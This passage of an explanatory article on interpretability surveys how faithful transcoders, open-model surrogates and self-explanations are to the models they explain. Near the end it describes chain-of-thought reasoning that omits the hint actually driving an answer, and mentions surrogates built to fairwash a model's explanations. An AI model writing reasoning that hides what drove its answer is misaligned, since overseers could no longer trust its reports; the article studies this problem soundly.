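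The errors suggest why. Whether the depth was odd or even was among the strongest signals in the queries and keys. In the sequence "( [ ]", the depth after each symbol is 1, 2 and 1. The bracket to close next was opened at an odd depth, and "(" is the only candidate. In "( [ { } ]", the depths are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and both "(" and "{" were opened at odd depths, so this signal alone is not enough to identify which one to close. The simplified models kept more information than that, but when they made mistakes, they attended to positions an even number of steps from the right one. The finer differences in depth accounted for little of the variation in the queries and keys, so the simplification discarded them, although the original model needed them.

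The failure was broader than the out-of-distribution failure that Friedman and colleagues describe. Fresh sequences generated in the same way as the training data gave nearly the same results as long sequences with new structures, because almost every fresh sequence has a new structure. The familiar test set was the unusual one, since none of its sequences was longer than 30 symbols. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the simplified models also made errors on short sequences with new structures. An analyst who tested only the familiar set would have got a misleadingly good result because its sequences were easier.

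Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that left the queries and keys unchanged but gave all the attention to the single best-matching position, a method known as hard attention. This version agreed closely with the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. At greater depths, the original often gave the most weight to the correct bracket but also gave some to others, which could make the prediction wrong. Hard attention prevented this mistake by ignoring the other brackets. Predictions based on this version would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting, whereas predictions based on the four-dimensional version would have underestimated it.

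The researchers repeated the first experiment on four-layer models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplifying a head changed the models' predictions more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In one model, the gap was largest for a head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. When the model had to repeat a word, simplifying that head left 75% of its correct predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Java code with deeper nesting showed no such gap, possibly because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The problem therefore depends on the task and seems worst when a model has to use one exact piece of information.

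### A layer that computes absolute values

The bracket study simplified a model by discarding information. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder is more restricted because it is trained to reproduce each layer's output. For example, two sorting programs that had to hold the same numbers in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But Olah also shows that a transcoder can get a single step wrong. Olah asks readers to treat the informal note like early results at a lab meeting.

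The layer in the example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It can do this exactly with two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For x = −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second 0.4. Most numbers in the training lists are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists learns almost exactly these neurons, so it is faithful by default.

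Olah then made one list appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the training data. This list, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature detects p and writes out p in a single step. The true layer has no such feature, and treats p like any other list. The transcoder learned it because training penalises active features, and the memorised solution needs only one to reproduce p, while the faithful solution needs three. Olah found that both repetition and pressure for sparsity were necessary, and that their product determined whether the feature appeared.

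A hand-made transcoder, more extreme than Olah's, shows what can go wrong. For simplicity, suppose the numbers in the lists are never negative. The transcoder has a memorised feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds its value to each of the first three outputs. The ordinary feature ReLU(x₁) is replaced with ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) so that it doesn't also respond to p, and the features for x₂ and x₃ are changed in the same way.

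| First three inputs | True output | Active neurons in the layer | Transcoder's output | Active features in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The transcoder is accurate on the repeated list and on lists with at most one non-zero number in the first three places, but it can be badly wrong on lists with two or more. If each number is non-zero 5% of the time, those lists make up less than 1% of the training data, so the average error would stay low.

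Language models memorise some passages, and a faithful transcoder should have features for those, so memorised features are not always a mistake. But a researcher who finds such a feature in a real transcoder can't tell from the feature alone whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the response to small changes

As a remedy, Olah proposes making the transcoder match both the layer's output and how that output changes with its input. In the example, the hand-made transcoder matches the true layer exactly at p but gives different outputs for inputs close to p. Raising the first number of p from 1 to 1.1 raises only the first output of the true layer. In the transcoder, it raises the memorised feature to 1.1, and so raises all three outputs.

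The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with an entry for the effect of each input on each output. For the first three numbers, the Jacobians at p are:

| | True layer: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the training objective, equal to the sum of the squared differences between the tables:

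‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6, even though the output error is zero. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and outputs, each table would have 16 million entries for every token. Olah avoids computing the tables by checking how both networks respond to a change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average with a small fraction of the computation.

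In the absolute-value example, this removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three numbers were still slightly distorted. Olah also warns that a transcoder can acquire barely active features with large weights, which improve the match between the Jacobians without improving the explanation, and that an exact match may be undesirable if a real layer does use superposition. A concept spread over ten neurons produces one large response and nine small ones, which come from the other concepts those neurons represent. An exact match would reproduce the small responses, which the transcoder was meant to remove.

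### Two steps in the model, one in the transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent the order of steps. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this risk in a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is Denmark. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, with earlier ones activating later ones. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, and is harmless if the later layers only repeat the same information. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

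Nobody knows which graph is right about Copenhagen. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, therefore uses a tiny model whose steps the researchers set by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

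e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If b is true and a is false, f is 1. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four corresponded to the four inputs for which the whole statement is true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected that a pair was equal and cancelled the answer. The transcoder had become a lookup table, and its graph shows the inputs producing i without e, f, g or h. Separate transcoders for each layer were just as accurate and did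 recover the second step.

Testing more inputs of the intended kind can't reveal the mistake, because there are only 16 and the transcoder gives the correct answer for all of them. The mistake does show up when someone changes the model's internal values. Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that e and g are both 1 and the answer is 1. If e is set to zero before the second layer reads it, the model computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The transcoder still gives 1, because it has no second-layer features that read e. Olah's Jacobian matching would probably also catch this if applied to the second layer, since the true neuron's output depends on e and the transcoder's doesn't. But it would also penalise a cross-layer feature that correctly summarised several layers of repetition, and providing such summaries is the main reason for using cross-layer features.

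### Why training favours the shortcut

The transcoder skipped the second step because doing so reduced the penalty. In the penalty, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of everything a feature writes to all layers, combined into one long vector. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the expression inside the tanh equals 1. The penalty is then tanh(1), or 0.76, before multiplying by λ. If the feature writes equally strongly to a second layer, the combined vector is only √2 times as long, and the penalty rises to tanh(1.41), or 0.89. Activating a separate feature in the second layer would instead add another 0.76. The faithful solution therefore adds about six times as much to the penalty as the shortcut does. Some other transcoders limit the number of active features, and writing to more layers doesn't count against that limit.

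A shortcut needs more features in total. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the same design would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need a feature for each of 1,024 combinations. The penalty does little to discourage this, because it counts only the features active at a given moment. The transcoder's size does limit the total number of features, and the researchers accept that lookup tables may be impractical for many of real models' computations.

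One suggested fix is to penalize a feature by the sum of the lengths of what it writes to each layer, so that the penalty for writing to two layers is twice that for writing to one. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, a family of open models, this made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones.

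### Signs of the same shortcut in real models

If cross-layer transcoders favour shortcuts, they should use many features in early layers and few in later ones. The ICML paper found this pattern in GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders trained under otherwise similar conditions had about the same number of active features in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from GPT-2 itself.

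They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on several dozen prompts. With separate transcoders, each layer contributed about equally to the predicted token. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, which may have differed in other ways.

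The most telling case is the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell". The graph from the separate transcoders includes features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs, which suggests that general knowledge of grammar helps. The cross-layer graph has no equivalent features and suggests that the model simply looks up the passage. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, Gemma predicted "selling" instead, and something similar happened with a licence they had made up. The verb features therefore correspond to something that can affect Gemma's output, which is fairly good evidence that the cross-layer graph left out a real step. It isn't proof, because nobody has the true circuit to compare with, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder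 could be right and the others wrong.

Newer results suggest that the imbalance isn't always so extreme. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, with a budget of 360 active features per token that could be divided among the layers in any way. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reproduce, got the most features, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. Layer 3 got 13.8, although it is easy to reproduce, and the last layer got only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the surplus in the early layers to their features' ability to write to later layers using little of the budget. The incentive therefore seems to operate in this model too, but it competes with the need to reproduce difficult layers well.

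Zhuo and colleagues also report more complete circuits, measured by how much of an attribution graph runs through features instead of error terms. This measures how much the transcoder missed, but it can't detect a skipped step. In the model of (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), there are no errors, so the graph would count as complete.

### Whether the right behaviour is enough

Researchers who discussed the XOR model disagreed about whether its transcoder had failed. Some held that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads people to expect the wrong behaviour on new inputs. On this view, a circuit diagram is a tool for prediction, so a one-step diagram that always predicts correctly does no harm. Others held that people build transcoders to learn how the original model produces its output, since the model already provides the output itself. By this standard, a one-step diagram of a two-step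 model is false even if the two always agree, as the two sorting programs do.

The first view has a practical advantage, because people can test predictions. It also sets a demanding standard, which the four-dimensional bracket model and the absolute-value transcoder both fail to meet. Ameisen and colleagues worry about mechanisms for a similar reason. A transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function, and go badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

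Even the XOR transcoder would fail if the inputs could be any numbers, not just 1 and −1. When c equals d, the true output i starts to rise once a − b exceeds 2. A single layer of features can reproduce that bend only with a feature that switches on at a − b = 2 for all values of c and d. But when c − d is 2, the true output has no bend at that point, so no finite set of first-layer features can match it everywhere. On the first view, this matters only if the model will ever receive such inputs.

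Matching a model's outputs on every input isn't enough for people who change the model. Developers remove components, suppress features and train models further, and they use explanations to decide what to change. Someone who believed the one-step diagram would wrongly expect that deleting e wouldn't affect the answer. That expectation is still a prediction about behaviour, but of an altered model. If we count such predictions, much of the disagreement disappears, because two procedures with different steps will usually respond differently when someone interferes with those steps. Ameisen and colleagues test mechanistic faithfulness by comparing such responses. For a user who will never alter the model, agreement on every input would be enough, but that user can't check every input and needs some other reason to expect agreement, such as evidence that the steps match.

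Agreement on outputs can't substitute for that evidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for a certain kind of circuit in language models of four sizes and didn't find it in the smallest. The replacement model for that size predicted the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, and the paper concludes that transcoder quality can't explain the missing circuit. Such high agreement does make a crude failure unlikely, but the XOR transcoder agreed with its model 100% of the time and was still missing a circuit. Supporting the paper's conclusion therefore requires a test that changes the model's internal numbers.

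Sensible-looking features do not guarantee a faithful explanation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several methods, including close relatives of transcoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and checking whether the available data could distinguish between them. For the XOR model, a record of inputs and outputs could not distinguish the two-step calculation from the lookup table, but a single change to e could.

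Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's newer tools, which translates a model's internal numbers into ordinary sentences. The tool's training rewards sentences from which a second network can reconstruct those numbers, but doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness.

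## Open models as stand-ins for closed language models

Researchers can replace a model's layers only if they have its parameters, which the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini keep secret. An outsider can send these models text and read the replies. At best, the programming interface (API) also returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to a few likely next tokens.

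LIME can explain a closed model using only its answers to queries, but it needs many queries. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 prompts would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. Outsiders therefore often study a different model. Some use an existing open model, such as Llama or Qwen, and hope that what they find also holds for the closed one. Others train a surrogate on the closed model's answers.

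In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta measured how well open models stand in for closed ones. They ran Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 with access to the models' internal numbers, and used APIs to query GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because these give users no log-probabilities, so the method cannot be used on some of the best-known closed models.

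The four benchmarks were BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage), WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options), ANLI (language inference) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension). In all four, the models choose from a fixed set of labels, as a sentiment classifier does, though none tests sentiment.

### Log-odds as a common scale

For a BoolQ prompt x, the log-odds are

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x)

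If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.80 and "false" 0.10, its log-odds are log 8, or 2.08. Negative log-odds mean that the model gives "false" the higher probability.

This number says something about the inside of the model even when nobody can look there. Just before it chooses a token, a language model has turned the whole prompt into a list of numbers, z. It also has a fixed list u for each token in its vocabulary. The log-probability of token t is

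log P(t) = z·u_t − C

where C depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, most of which the API doesn't return. But C is the same for "true" and "false", so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

ℓ(x) = z·(u_true − u_false) = z·v

The log-odds therefore measure how far z points in the direction v, which separates the two answers.

To find out what an answer depends on, Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time and ran the model again. The attribution of a sentence is

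Δℓ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the sentence)

If deleting the sentence makes both probabilities 0.40, the log-odds fall to 0 and the sentence's attribution is 2.08. The researchers did this for every sentence in 3,270 BoolQ prompts, including the instructions and the question. They also deleted single words, using a random sample of 10,000 out of nearly half a million.

### Four kinds of agreement

All the measures for BoolQ use r², the squared correlation between two sets of numbers. It is 1 if the numbers from one model are an exact linear function of those from the other, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The models need not be equally confident. For a surrogate S and a target T,

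prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

An invented example shows how the two can differ. A passage about a museum has three sentences, and the question is whether the museum opens on Mondays. Both models answer "true" with log-odds of 4.

| Sentence deleted | Attribution in the surrogate | Attribution in the target |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens every day except Christmas. | 3.0 | 0.5 |
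| Visitors pay half price on Mondays. | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| The café serves soup. | 0 | 0 |

The models give the same answer with the same confidence, but r² for the three attributions is only 0.04. Someone who used the surrogate to explain the target would point to the wrong sentence.

Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the two models, so it requires access to both. If a deletion changes z by Δz, the attribution is the product of three factors:

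Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

‖Δz‖ is the size of the internal change, and the cosine, or alignment, is how closely the change follows the direction that matters for the answer. The length of v is fixed for each model. Chlenski and colleagues computed r² between two models for the size, for the alignment and for α, the attention weight on each sentence:

r²(‖Δz_S‖, ‖Δz_T‖), r²(cos_S, cos_T) and r²(α_S, α_T)

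Finally, cross-level fidelity measures whether the internals of the surrogate predict the attributions of the target:

cross-level fidelity = r²(α_S, Δℓ_T)

This comes closest to what outsiders want when they study an open model to learn about a closed one, and it requires access only to the open model's internals.

### What the models agreed on

The table gives the median r² on BoolQ. The rows for prediction and attribution fidelity cover all 55 pairs of models, and the next three rows cover the ten pairs of open models. The last row shows how well each open model predicts the attributions of all the others.

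| Measure | Sentences deleted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Attention, averaged over layers and heads | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Alignment of the internal change | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| Attention in one model, attributions in another | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With sentence deletions, predictions agreed better than attributions in all 55 pairs. Pairs of one open model and one API model did slightly worse than average, with medians of 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall in attribution fidelity. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five times and found that, even with this noise, any pair could have reached a fidelity of at least 0.91.

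Some of the 0.451 attribution fidelity has little to do with the sentences' content. When the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the models had given the same answers, r² was still 0.175. This is because deleting the question makes both models less likely to give their original answers. For sentences from the passage alone, attribution fidelity was 0.404 and the shuffled figure only 0.017, so the models' attributions agree moderately on the evidence.

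Attention looks like the closest match between models, but it is almost useless for explaining a closed model's predictions. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose predictions resembled those of no other model, attended to the same parts of the text as the larger ones. The cross-level figure of 0.002 understates the relationship between attention and attributions, because attributions can be negative and attention weights cannot. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions, attention accounted for about 0.20 of the variation in their size, or 0.14 for passage sentences. That is still a poor basis for an explanation, and it adds to the doubts that the 2019 debate raised about attention within a single model.

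They call the general pattern an "access–validity inversion", meaning that signals from inside a model predict its behaviour worse than experiments anyone can run from outside. This describes attention well, but it fits the size of the internal change less well. On passage sentences, that size accounted for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions.

### How much of the agreement is about the right answer

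The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 is less fair than it looks. Suppose two models have average log-odds of 4 when the correct answer is "true" and −4 when it is "false", and each varies independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. Within either group of questions, r² is 0. But if we pool equal numbers of both, the correlation is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8, and r² is 0.64, entirely because both models tend to answer correctly.

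Attributions mostly avoid this problem because they are differences, so whatever the correct answer adds to the log-odds cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for each correct answer:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs, out of 55, with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
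| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

The gap nearly closes within each answer, and it reverses when both models are right. The pooled medians therefore don't show that models generally agree on answers but disagree on the reasons for them. The abstract of the ICML-listed version of *Surrogate Fidelity* stated that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour. The later version keeps the pooled result but adds that it partly reflects agreement on answers.

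The reversal also needs some caution, because keeping only the prompts that both models answer correctly removes every case where either model's log-odds fall on the wrong side of zero, and cutting off part of a range usually lowers a correlation. The breakdown also uses sentence deletions. When single words were deleted instead, attribution fidelity was 0.168, well below even the prediction fidelities of 0.498 and 0.407 within one answer. I therefore expect some real disagreement about individual words to remain after the correction, though how much is unclear.

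Agreement on predictions is still a good way to choose a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, prediction and attribution fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.94, so the open model whose answers best match a closed model's probably also has the closest attributions. But an analyst can't determine from agreement on predictions how closely the attributions match.

A surrogate can pass one test and fail another. On 400 ANLI prompts, the researchers replaced the general instructions with ten alternatives and recorded how each model's log-odds shifted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, had a prediction fidelity of 0.840 under the new instructions, but r² for the shifts was only 0.095, so GPT-4.1's shifts would have been little help in predicting GPT-4o's.

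### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

Averages over thousands of prompts are little help in explaining a single answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore looked for a sign in the open model alone that its explanation would also apply to the closed model. They used Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate for GPT-4o and defined Qwen's support on a prompt as the largest attribution of any passage sentence in favour of Qwen's own answer. High support means that Qwen's answer depends heavily on one sentence.

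On the third of prompts with the highest support, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen was also the one that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. On the rest, the two matched 47% of the time. On the high-support prompts, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time, so much of the agreement doesn't require a language model. Still, 82% is about as high as could be expected, since pairs of API models agreed with each other on 78% of the same prompts.

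Results were similar for the other five API models and with Llama 3.1-8B as the surrogate. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence instead of its support did not raise the rate of matching sentences for any target, since a model can be certain of an answer without depending on any one sentence.

The method works mainly when the surrogate answers "true". A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a false answer often depends on information the passage omits, which deleting sentences can't identify. Even when support was high, Qwen's top sentence matched the target's on only 53% to 68% of the prompts that Qwen answered "false", depending on the target.

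Agreement between Qwen and a target is also weakest when the target answers wrongly and Qwen answers correctly, which is when an auditor would most want it. In those cases, their top sentences matched on only 40% to 49% of high-support prompts, compared with 66% to 80% when Qwen made the same mistake. Qwen can therefore help explain an error by GPT-4o if it makes the same error, but when it answers correctly, its top sentences mostly show how to get the question right.

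### Cheaper LIME explanations of GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues are much more optimistic about open models, partly because they measured something different. They run LIME on a small model such as Qwen 2.5-7B and use the result to explain GPT-4o. First, a statistical test on up to 50 examples must show that the small model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of LIME explanations made from GPT-4o itself. Then, for each new input, the two models must give the same answer, or the user pays for a LIME explanation made from GPT-4o. This saved up to 88% of the cost of explaining GPT-4o, and explanations from the 7B and 14B Qwen models passed the 90% threshold on six datasets, including two sentiment datasets.

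Fidelity here is the share of altered texts on which LIME's linear surrogate gives the same label as GPT-4o. Most alterations leave the label unchanged, which weakens this measure as it did in the restaurant-review study by Lam and colleagues. Suppose GPT-4o keeps its label on 86% of the altered versions of a review, and a surrogate fitted to GPT-4o matches it on 95%. A surrogate that always repeats the original label would match GPT-4o on 86%, which is 91% of the fitted surrogate's fidelity, yet it would provide no information about any word. If these figures were typical, such a surrogate would pass the first check. The second check keeps only inputs on which the two models agree, so it also selects for agreement on answers.

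Better evidence comes from using the explanations to repair prompts. Liu and colleagues added harmful examples to GPT-4o's sentiment prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative attribution. Accuracy recovered to 94.0% when the attributions came from a Qwen model and 94.2% when they came from GPT-4o itself, compared with 87.1% when examples were deleted at random. A developer could reasonably rely on Qwen's explanations for this purpose, but the result isn't strong evidence that they are faithful to GPT-4o, because an example that misleads Qwen may well mislead any model, even if the models reach their answers by different steps.

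### A readable surrogate trained on a model's labels

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, train a new surrogate instead of borrowing an open model. Their system, ProtoSurE, copies a language model's classifications using prototypes, which are typical sentences such as praise for a clean room. It works in three steps:

1. It splits the review into sentences.
2. An encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers.
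3. It measures how similar each sentence is to each prototype, multiplies the similarities by learned weights, and adds up the results for each label.

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a hotel review. The table shows only the most important prototype for each sentence.

| Sentence praises | Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spotless room and comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
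| The helpful staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The positive score is 2.02 and the negative score is 0.45, so the surrogate labels the review positive. This arithmetic is easy to follow, but the similarities it uses come from an encoder that people can't interpret.

Training minimises

CrossEntropy(ŷ, ỹ) + 0.1 · L_proto + 0.1 · L_diversity

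where ŷ is the language model's label and ỹ is the surrogate's prediction. The other two terms push every prototype to resemble at least one real sentence and to differ from the other prototypes. ProtoSurE can also use the language model's own attributions, as hints about which words to emphasise. This raised agreement by less than one percentage point, and the version in the main experiments traces signals back through the attention layers, which an outsider can't do with a closed model.

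The surrogate agreed with four open language models on 89.6% of labels on average, and with Llama 3.1-8B on 98.4% of hotel reviews. Wei and colleagues conclude from this that the surrogate's readable reasoning faithfully explains the language model. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Explain* (2025), more carefully says in its ethics section that the explanations are only as faithful as the surrogate's approximation.

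High agreement on hotel reviews is also weak evidence of copying. If a language model and an unrelated classifier each label 97% of reviews correctly, they must agree on at least 94% of them, even without any copying. The same problem inflated prediction fidelity on BoolQ.

Besides measuring agreement, Wei and colleagues run comprehensiveness, sufficiency and similar tests on the original language model, using the sentences that ProtoSurE rates as most important. The table compares ProtoSurE with the best of four other methods for Llama 3.1-8B.

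| Test | Film reviews: ProtoSurE | Film reviews: best other | Hotel reviews: ProtoSurE | Hotel reviews: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.156 | 0.118 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.214 | 0.205 | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| Share of sentences removed before the label changes (lower is better) | 0.645 | 0.684 | 0.634 | 0.694 |
| Labels changed by removing the top sentence (higher is better) | 22.5% | 19.7% | 21.6% | 20.5% |
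| Rank correlation with the effect of deleting each sentence (higher is better) | −0.035 | −0.005 | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| Rank correlation when adding sentences back in order (higher is better) | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.210 |

ProtoSurE does somewhat better overall than the methods it was compared with, though they were at a disadvantage. They score single tokens, and Wei and colleagues averaged those scores over each sentence, whereas ProtoSurE works with sentences from the start.

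The fifth row worries me most. It compares the importance ProtoSurE assigns to each sentence with how much the language model's confidence falls when that sentence alone is removed. Across all four models and both kinds of review, the correlation was between −0.035 and 0.084, so the surrogate's ranking was almost unrelated to these effects. For GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews it was −0.239, so the sentences ProtoSurE rated higher tended to matter less. The paper counts this as a success because the other methods scored even lower.

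Noise can explain part of this result. When a model is nearly certain about a review, removing one sentence barely changes its prediction, and the order of many tiny effects is mostly noise. Chlenski and colleagues found that even between two runs of GPT-4o, the rankings of attributions were less consistent than their values. But noise should pull a correlation towards zero, so it doesn't explain a clearly negative one.

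### Comparing the attributions of surrogate and original

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. One group, internal faithfulness, deals with exactly this gap between matching labels and matching reasons. The analyst applies the same attribution method to the surrogate and to the original, then compares the results, for instance by counting how many of the top k features they share:

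overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

This check would have caught the surrogate that relied on "broken" instead of "refund". On every review containing both words, deleting one word at a time would rank "broken" first for the surrogate and "refund" first for the black box, so the overlap at k = 1 would be zero.

Attribution fidelity in *Surrogate Fidelity* is a check of this kind because it applies the same deletions to both models. The rank correlation for ProtoSurE is similar, but it compares the surrogate's built-in scores with the effects of deletions in the language model. A low correlation could therefore mean that the two models rely on different sentences, or only that the built-in scores poorly predict how deletions affect the surrogate itself. Deleting sentences from the surrogate's input as well would separate these possibilities, and it would take little compute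 because the surrogate is small.

The comparison depends on a reliable attribution method. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that for any classifier, someone can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. Low overlap could therefore come from differences that don't affect predictions on real reviews. High overlap doesn't rule out deception, because a company could build a surrogate to make its model look fair and shape the surrogate's maps to match. The paper also proposes a modification that makes several attribution methods harder to manipulate.

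*Good Teachers Explain* (2024) adds a training term that rewards a small model for having explanations similar to those of the large model it copies. The small models then agreed with the large ones more often, especially when training data was scarce, and their explanations were similar too. This is probably a better way to build a surrogate than matching labels alone. But similar attributions are no longer independent evidence once training has rewarded them, so an analyst would have to test the surrogate with a kind of change that training did not use, such as rewritten sentences or new instructions.

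Exposing the lookup table that replaced the two-step XOR calculation required changing the model's internal numbers, because no change to the input would have revealed it. With a closed model, only the company that owns it can make such a change.

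## Language models that explain their own answers

Anyone who can query a closed model can also ask it to explain its answers. A language model that labels a restaurant review negative can usually give a reason, such as the customer's anger at the waiter. Unlike a surrogate's explanation, this self-explanation comes from the same network that produced the label. But ordinary training does nothing to make it accurate. The model learns to predict text that people have written, then to produce answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Neither stage compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. A model trained on many explanations of negative reviews can therefore write a convincing one for any negative label, whatever led to that label.

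Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Some recent experiments suggest that this claim is too strong. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so a user may get reasons for a decision the model would not otherwise have made.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

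Each token a language model generates can depend on all the text before it. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore affect the answer, while a justification written afterwards cannot. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in the text a model writes to explain its answer. The text has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects what drove the decision, and causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it. A chain of thought can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. Suppose a hint in the prompt leads a model to write an argument for answer A that doesn't mention the hint, and the argument then leads the model to choose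 A. Changing the argument would change the answer, but someone reading the argument would not learn about the hint.

### Planting a hint

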